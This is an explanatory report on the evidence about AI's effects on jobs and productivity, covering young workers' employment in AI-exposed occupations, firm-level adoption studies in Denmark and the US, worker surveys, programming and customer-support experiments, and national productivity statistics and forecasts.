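In news coverage, the study's main figure rose from 13 to 16 to 19 per cent, but the last figure measures something different. The first version reported a 13 per cent relative decline, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) updated to 16 per cent that November. Both figures compare jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a company stops hiring altogether, its more exposed and less exposed jobs both shrink, so the comparison removes the effect of the hiring freeze.

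The 19 per cent figure compares young workers across all firms, without that adjustment. By this simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and widened by 4 points in 11 months. The comparison within firms has become less reliable. It still points to a decline for young workers, but its precision varies between samples, and its estimates changed more than the simple figures when the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations. The simple comparison is easier to check, but other differences between firms are more likely to distort it.

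The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a public dashboard that updates employment trends each month, so readers can see whether the gap keeps growing.

### How a steady total can hide the losses

A gap of 19 per cent can disappear in the national total because young workers are a small part of the workforce. Suppose a town has 10,000 workers, and employment among its young people changes at the same rates as in the study.

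| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25, in exposed jobs | 600 | 534 |
| Aged 22 to 25, in other jobs | 400 | 440 |
| Older workers | 9,000 | 9,026 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total is unchanged because employers have taken on 26 more older workers, an increase of only 0.3 per cent. If exposed jobs for young people had grown as fast as their other jobs, there would be 660 instead of 534. That difference of 126 jobs is about 1.3 per cent of all employment in the town.

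Employers could have made this change without dismissing anyone. Workers leave the youngest group each year when they turn 26, so the group shrinks as soon as firms hire fewer replacements. Unemployment need not rise either, because some of the graduates who would have got an exposed job may have taken one of the 40 extra jobs elsewhere, and others may have stayed at university. The figures for the town as a whole would therefore look healthy even though it had become harder to start a career in an office.

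### Did interest rates cause the fall?

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, companies invest less and hire fewer people. Many technology firms had also overhired during the pandemic. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, have argued that these events could explain much of the decline in junior hiring. Google sells AI, so it would benefit if people accepted this explanation, but the timing does weaken the case that chatbots caused the decline.

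Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied by checking whether the occupations more exposed to AI were also the ones most sensitive to interest rates. They found that these occupations were generally less sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but is hardly exposed to AI. They then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one possible explanation at a time.

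| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates does not change the result, but the adjustment may not capture how the rate increases of 2022 affected software companies or banks. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

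The timing since 2022 is better evidence. Rates later stabilised and then came down, but the gap kept widening until the data ended in mid-2026. The end of the pandemic boom cannot explain the whole gap either. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and left relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

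A general hiring slowdown is harder to rule out as a cause than interest rates. Since 2022 American employers have both hired and dismissed fewer people, which hurts new graduates looking for work more than people who already have jobs. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit workers of about that age hardest in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, report similar gaps in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for the youngest group are more erratic. The slowdown probably contributed to the fall, but these results suggest that it was not the only cause.

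### Education and the national surveys

Education is a more serious problem. When the economists adjust for the share of workers with a degree, the gap halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Many of these graduates were at school or university during the pandemic, and employers may have found them less well prepared.

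The adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect. Language models are especially good at what people learn from books and lectures, so if AI were responsible, it would harm graduates' jobs first. At most 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have degrees, so few cases can separate the two explanations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, and the ADP data alone cannot narrow it much.

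National surveys show a much smaller gap than the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. That difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the ADP records, the gap was 13.2 points over the same period.

Most of the disagreement comes from a few sectors.

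| Sector | Gap in ADP records | Gap in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, the sectors where people worry most about AI. In schools, hospitals and government offices, the national survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than other jobs. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may have found office work in these places instead. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference between the sources, but the comparison is still a good reason not to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

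Unemployment among recent graduates has not risen noticeably so far, though it would not necessarily rise if they were finding other work. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with official survey data for June, July and August 2026. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

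This result does not contradict the Stanford study, because an accounting graduate who takes a warehouse job is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The result does count against the stronger claim that AI had left large numbers of new graduates without any work.

The Budget Lab at Yale University also looked for disruption by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations changes. It measures the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the mix at the starting date. In October 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread through offices, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. Like the unemployment rate, this measure covers the whole workforce, so a change as small as the one in the invented town would hardly affect it. The Yale result is therefore strong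 evidence against mass replacement but only weak evidence about first jobs.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures only what AI could do in a job. If AI caused the fall in young workers' employment, the fall should be larger at firms that use it. Denmark has unusually good records for checking this, but they have led to two different answers.

Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish study found no change in chatbot users' hours, also compared workplaces. As in the United States, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces hired and lost about the same numbers and kinds of people as the others, and their total pay did not change either. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest effects up to the end of 2024.

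Chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, often moving into office support or IT support. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may not have caused these changes, since ambitious workers may be quicker both to try new software and to change jobs.

The second answer comes from Denmark's central bank. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and followed their monthly payrolls to late 2025. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Relative to comparable firms, employment at firms that adopted AI was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

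The whole difference came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. Employment fell about 15 per cent behind at these firms but did not fall behind at larger adopters. As in the American data, firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more, and young graduates were affected most. Employment in exposed occupations at firms that adopted AI was 25 per cent below its earlier path, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations.

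The central bank's later data can explain some of the disagreement between the two Danish studies, because the gap in its figures grew steadily and Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop a year earlier. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard used a survey that asked workers in 11 occupations whether their employers encouraged chatbot use, while the central bank used an official survey that asked firms whether they used AI. Two years is also a short period from which to project a firm's growth, especially just after a pandemic. If the adopters had been growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, their growth would probably have slowed anyway.

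Bonin and her colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference. A firm that decides to stay small and cut costs might both buy AI and stop hiring. They also find that the shrinking adopters employ too few people to have changed total Danish employment much. Employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but AI adopters account for only about a quarter of the decline. Even so, theirs is the more worrying of the two studies, because its data run later and the losses it measured were largest where AI can do the most.

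### Why firms that spend on AI may hire more

An American study points in the opposite direction. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see what its customers spend on AI, worked with Revelio Labs, which collects employment data. They found that the firms spending most on AI had increased employment by about 10 per cent more than similar firms that did not yet use it, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the pattern also held for entry-level jobs, which people usually think are most at risk. Sam Altman similarly said that the companies he knew with the most aggressive AI programmes were also hiring the most.

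But a growing firm would probably spend more on AI even if AI did nothing for its growth. Suppose a software company raises $20 million from investors and uses it to expand from 100 employees to 150. Each employee gets a $30-a-month AI licence, so the bill rises by half. The company also gives its programmers more expensive tools, because it has money to spend and a product to finish quickly. A researcher would see high AI spending and rapid hiring, although the investors' money caused both.

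Comparing similar firms reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two companies can have the same size, industry and past growth when only one has just won a large contract, which would not appear in records of past spending. A better test would need firms that started using AI for a reason unrelated to their prospects. A firm could also use AI to grow by taking customers from its rivals, whose staff would then lose their jobs.

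The Ramp study shows that firms can use AI heavily and still hire rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms buy AI mainly to cut staff. This finding is easier to reconcile with the Danish central bank's result, because American companies with fast-growing sales can use AI to do more, while a small Danish firm with steady sales can use it to put off hiring. Neither study measured whether sales explain the difference.

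How firms describe their use of AI suggests why the effects might be small so far. In figures that Noahpinion quotes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, 44 per cent of firms using AI said it helped with work an employee already did. About 10 per cent said it performed a task an employee used to do, which economists call displacement, and 11 per cent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. But these figures count firms, and a task lost at one firm might have occupied far more people than a new task at another, especially as AI may do the new task itself.

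### Asking workers whether AI took their job

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026 for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and a similar share were not sure. About 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data to train it, and 9 per cent reported a promotion or other advancement connected with AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the survey and says that Dixon, who considers himself a pessimist about AI, found the result surprising.

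Three per cent of American workers is still about 4.9 million people. Given the sample size, the true share who would answer yes is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, or roughly 3.4 to 6.5 million. Employers have attributed only about 214,000 announced job cuts to AI since 2023, so either employers have greatly understated AI's role or many workers have overstated it.

Workers often cannot know why they lost a job. In February 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 employed Americans, and only 1 per cent of those who had been through a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason. Far more mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, either of which could involve AI. In a July survey for the careers company ResumeGenius, 53 per cent of laid-off workers believed AI or automation had contributed, though only 22 per cent said their employer had confirmed it. ResumeGenius used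 a commercial panel of volunteers, so its sample is less reliable than Gallup's. The questions also differed, and people are more likely to say that AI contributed to a layoff than that it was the main cause.

Dixon's survey also missed everyone who was out of work, so the people who told YouGov they had lost a job to AI had all found another by the summer of 2026. Nor could the survey count jobs that employers decided not to advertise. A graduate who found fewer openings because firms had cut junior hiring would not have lost a job, and might not know that firms had cut back. Both the ADP records and the Danish central bank's study suggest that employers adjust by hiring less, so unadvertised jobs could account for a large part of any effect AI has had.

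Six per cent of workers said they had got jobs that did not exist before AI. If they were right, nearly 10 million Americans would have done work such as labelling data or checking that AI systems comply with the law, which seems far too many. Some probably counted an ordinary job that now involves AI, and other respondents may have interpreted the question about lost jobs just as loosely.

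## What the productivity data show since 2022

Companies selling AI promised executives that each employee would get more work done. AI often has this effect in experiments on single tasks. The gains in finished products are much smaller, and economists disagree about whether AI has raised US productivity at all.

Some of this shrinkage is simple arithmetic. Suppose AI halves the time people need to write a report.

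| Where we measure the saving | Assumption | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| The task | AI halves the writing time | 50 per cent |
| The employee | Writing takes 10 hours of a 40-hour week | 12.5 per cent |
| The firm | Such jobs account for 40 per cent of its hours | 5 per cent |
| The economy | Such firms account for a fifth of all hours | 1 per cent |

Real gains can shrink further because someone has to check the reports, or because the firm merely takes customers from a rival. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas adds that people in experiments often receive training and a suitable task, while ordinary employees may not know how to use AI well.

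### Experiments on single tasks

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support in a paper first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025. A company introduced an AI assistant for its support agents in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) gives the sample as 5,179 agents. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At that rate, 88 agents could do the work of 100.

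Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. The assistant may have passed on the better agents' methods. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) considers this explanation consistent with the evidence. The paper describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI seemed to disrupt the best agents' routines.

Employment of young workers has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which could happen even if AI helps beginners most. A manager whose beginners become more productive may hire fewer of them, and a company whose software answers customers by itself doesn't need beginners for that work.

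Trials with programmers gave conflicting results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those who used an assistant that suggested the next piece of code completed 26 per cent more tasks, although the margin of error puts the increase between about 6 and 46 per cent.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI slowed developers down. For the study, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had increased their time by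 19 per cent.

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved a fifth of the time would have guessed that the same task took 89 minutes by hand. This error matters more to AI buyers than the slowdown does, because much of the sales evidence, including Microsoft's figure of 14 minutes saved per day with Copilot, consists of users' own estimates.

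METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reports that the ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR also considers them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others.

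Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI would save 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three, or 27.5 per cent overall. If the developer withholds those three from the experiment, the measured saving is only 5 per cent. The true gain in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than METR measured.

The tools have also improved. Developers in the first trial mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. By late 2025 many worked with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Although the slowdown is good evidence about early 2025, it is therefore a poor guide to how the tools a company would buy today affect productivity.

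Self-reports remain hard to interpret. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

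### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per developer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally check before merging.

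Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounts for only part of this increase, according to He and colleagues. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46 per cent gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

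The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and AI programs took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which suggests that quality held up at least roughly.

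Other companies may have had more trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software development to a stage closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared them with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

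| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers therefore made 180 per cent more commits but published only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage produced with human work such as reviewing. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and review have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), one stage works like this:

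output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If code and review both start at 1, output is also 1. Unless people review more, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. AI could loosen this limit by reviewing code too, as it had started to do at the company with the doubling target.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Some of the gains could also be in software that companies write for their own staff, which the marketplaces don't include.

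### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, published in early 2026 by the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Over the next three years, executives on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from producing more and half from employing fewer people.

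Executives increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). An executive can truthfully praise one successful AI project on a call and still report in a survey that AI has not changed the company's overall productivity.

### The claim that 95 per cent of projects fail

Sceptics often quote the claim in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30 billion to $40 billion of spending on generative AI. The report came from NANDA, an MIT project that develops systems for AI agents to work together. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. This sample is too small and unusual to support a precise failure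 rate.

The definition of failure is a bigger problem. Of the organisations in the report, 60 per cent had considered AI tools made for particular business tasks, 20 per cent had tested one in a pilot project and 5 per cent had put one into regular use. The other 95 per cent include the 80 per cent that had never tested one. Of those that had run a pilot, a quarter put the tool into regular use, so the failure rate for pilots was 75 per cent.

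General-purpose chatbots did better, and about 40 per cent of organisations deployed them. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) also criticises the report for not explaining the sample sizes behind its chart.

NANDA counted a return only if it showed up in a company's profits, so time that employees saved might not count. According to Fortune (2025), the same report found that workers at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs. NANDA also had a reason to stress the failure of existing tools. The newsletter AI Realist argues that the report's framing supports the group's own plans for a common standard for agents.

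The research ended in June 2025, so it does not measure how the agents of 2026 perform. It does support the narrower point that many companies struggled to turn promising demonstrations into tools people used every day.

### Is AI behind faster US productivity growth?

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Times of Oman's report on the official release, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. An hour of work now produces about 5 per cent more than it would have at the earlier pace.

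These figures are less exact than they look. Officials have raised their estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figures for hours worked, which raised growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, half the size of that revision.

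The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the faster productivity growth. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, points out that growth accelerated when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. They note that most firms still use AI little or not at all.

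*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead attributes the rise in output per hour to labour hoarding during the pandemic. Firms kept more workers than they needed because they feared they could not replace them, and later they could increase output without hiring many more people. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, this hoarding explained which industries became more productive, while six measures of exposure to AI did not.

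According to the same summary, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to March 2026, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.07 per cent, adjusted for how hard firms were using their staff and equipment. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of productivity growth not explained by workers' skills or the equipment they use. New technology usually raises it, so such a small rise is strong evidence against a large effect from AI.

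Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on economics, is more optimistic. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total to productivity since 2019, roughly a tenth of the extra growth over that period. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that he saw no "AI miracle" in the data.

Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate entry that identifies AI's economic effect. Building data centres for AI also raises output whether or not the customers of those data centres become more productive, so growth from construction is not evidence that AI makes its users more productive.

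Workers' hourly compensation rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation over the year, about half as fast as output per hour, and their share of output fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could explain this pattern, but so could low job turnover. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that low turnover could be holding back both wages and productivity, since people often change jobs to find better pay or a better use for their skills.

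### Acemoglu's calculation and its assumptions

Acemoglu made his low forecast in 2024 by multiplying four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them with the numbers that economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
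| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Saving in labour cost on each task | 27 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66 per cent | 6.8 per cent |

Acemoglu's numbers imply a 14.4 per cent cost saving on 4.6 per cent of all tasks, or 0.66 per cent overall. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times as large as Acemoglu's, but multiplying them gives a result ten times as large.

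Acemoglu's first two inputs are the most out of date, because AI has become much cheaper and more capable since he chose them. If both inputs have doubled, the gain is four times as large, or about 2.7 per cent over ten years, which is still less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

The 27 per cent saving has proved more accurate. If developers publish 30 per cent more releases in the same hours, each release takes 23 per cent less labour. A seller could report a much higher saving by counting commits, which customers do not buy, instead of releases.

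Other economists expect more. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) examines 65 American industries and estimates a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade. The paper also describes a Baumol effect. If AI makes accounting cheap but hardly changes nursing, people will spend a growing share of their money on nursing, and overall growth will depend more on work that AI does not improve.

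*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers an even wider range in its scenarios for 2030. By the Stone Center's calculation, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the modest scenario and 2.10 in the extreme one. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the choice of inputs, and nobody has yet measured the share of tasks across the whole economy that firms can profitably automate.

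### Do the gains arrive late?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in the 2010s that firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI. If so, measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The other 90 produce 90 per cent of the usual output, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, and anyone who looked only at that year would conclude that AI had failed. But if the redesign then makes everyone 20 per cent more productive, output rises to 120 per cent of its original level once the ten return to their normal work.

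Furman thinks some firms are now in that first year, having hired people to work out how to use AI, while most have not started using it on a large scale. He estimates that perhaps 10 per cent have made large gains. The company with the doubling target partly fits the argument. Its developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then rose further as they gained experience. The gains were larger in newer code than in old. But the company reached its target in ten months, far less than the decades factories took to make full use of electric motors.

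This forecast has no deadline, so it can be used to excuse poor results indefinitely. In 2018, Syverson was already telling an audience at the Dallas Fed that advances in AI had not yet worked their way through the economy, according to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018). Comparing the productivity of firms that redesigned their work with that of similar firms that only bought licences would be a fairer test than the national figures.

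### What buyers can expect

Executives have good evidence that AI can speed up customer support and programming, but much less that a company can cut its staff in proportion to the time saved. People still have to review the work and handle the parts AI does badly. National productivity growth doesn't prove that AI is worth the money either.

Even smaller productivity gains may justify buying the tools. By April 2026, developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were each using an average of $856 worth of Claude Code a month, or about $10,000 a year. For a company with 100 developers who each cost $150,000 a year, that would add about $1 million to an annual bill of $15 million. The tools would pay for themselves if the developers produced 7 per cent more work of equal value, so a 30 per cent rise in releases would be more than enough. But if nobody used the extra releases, the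 $1 million a year would be wasted.
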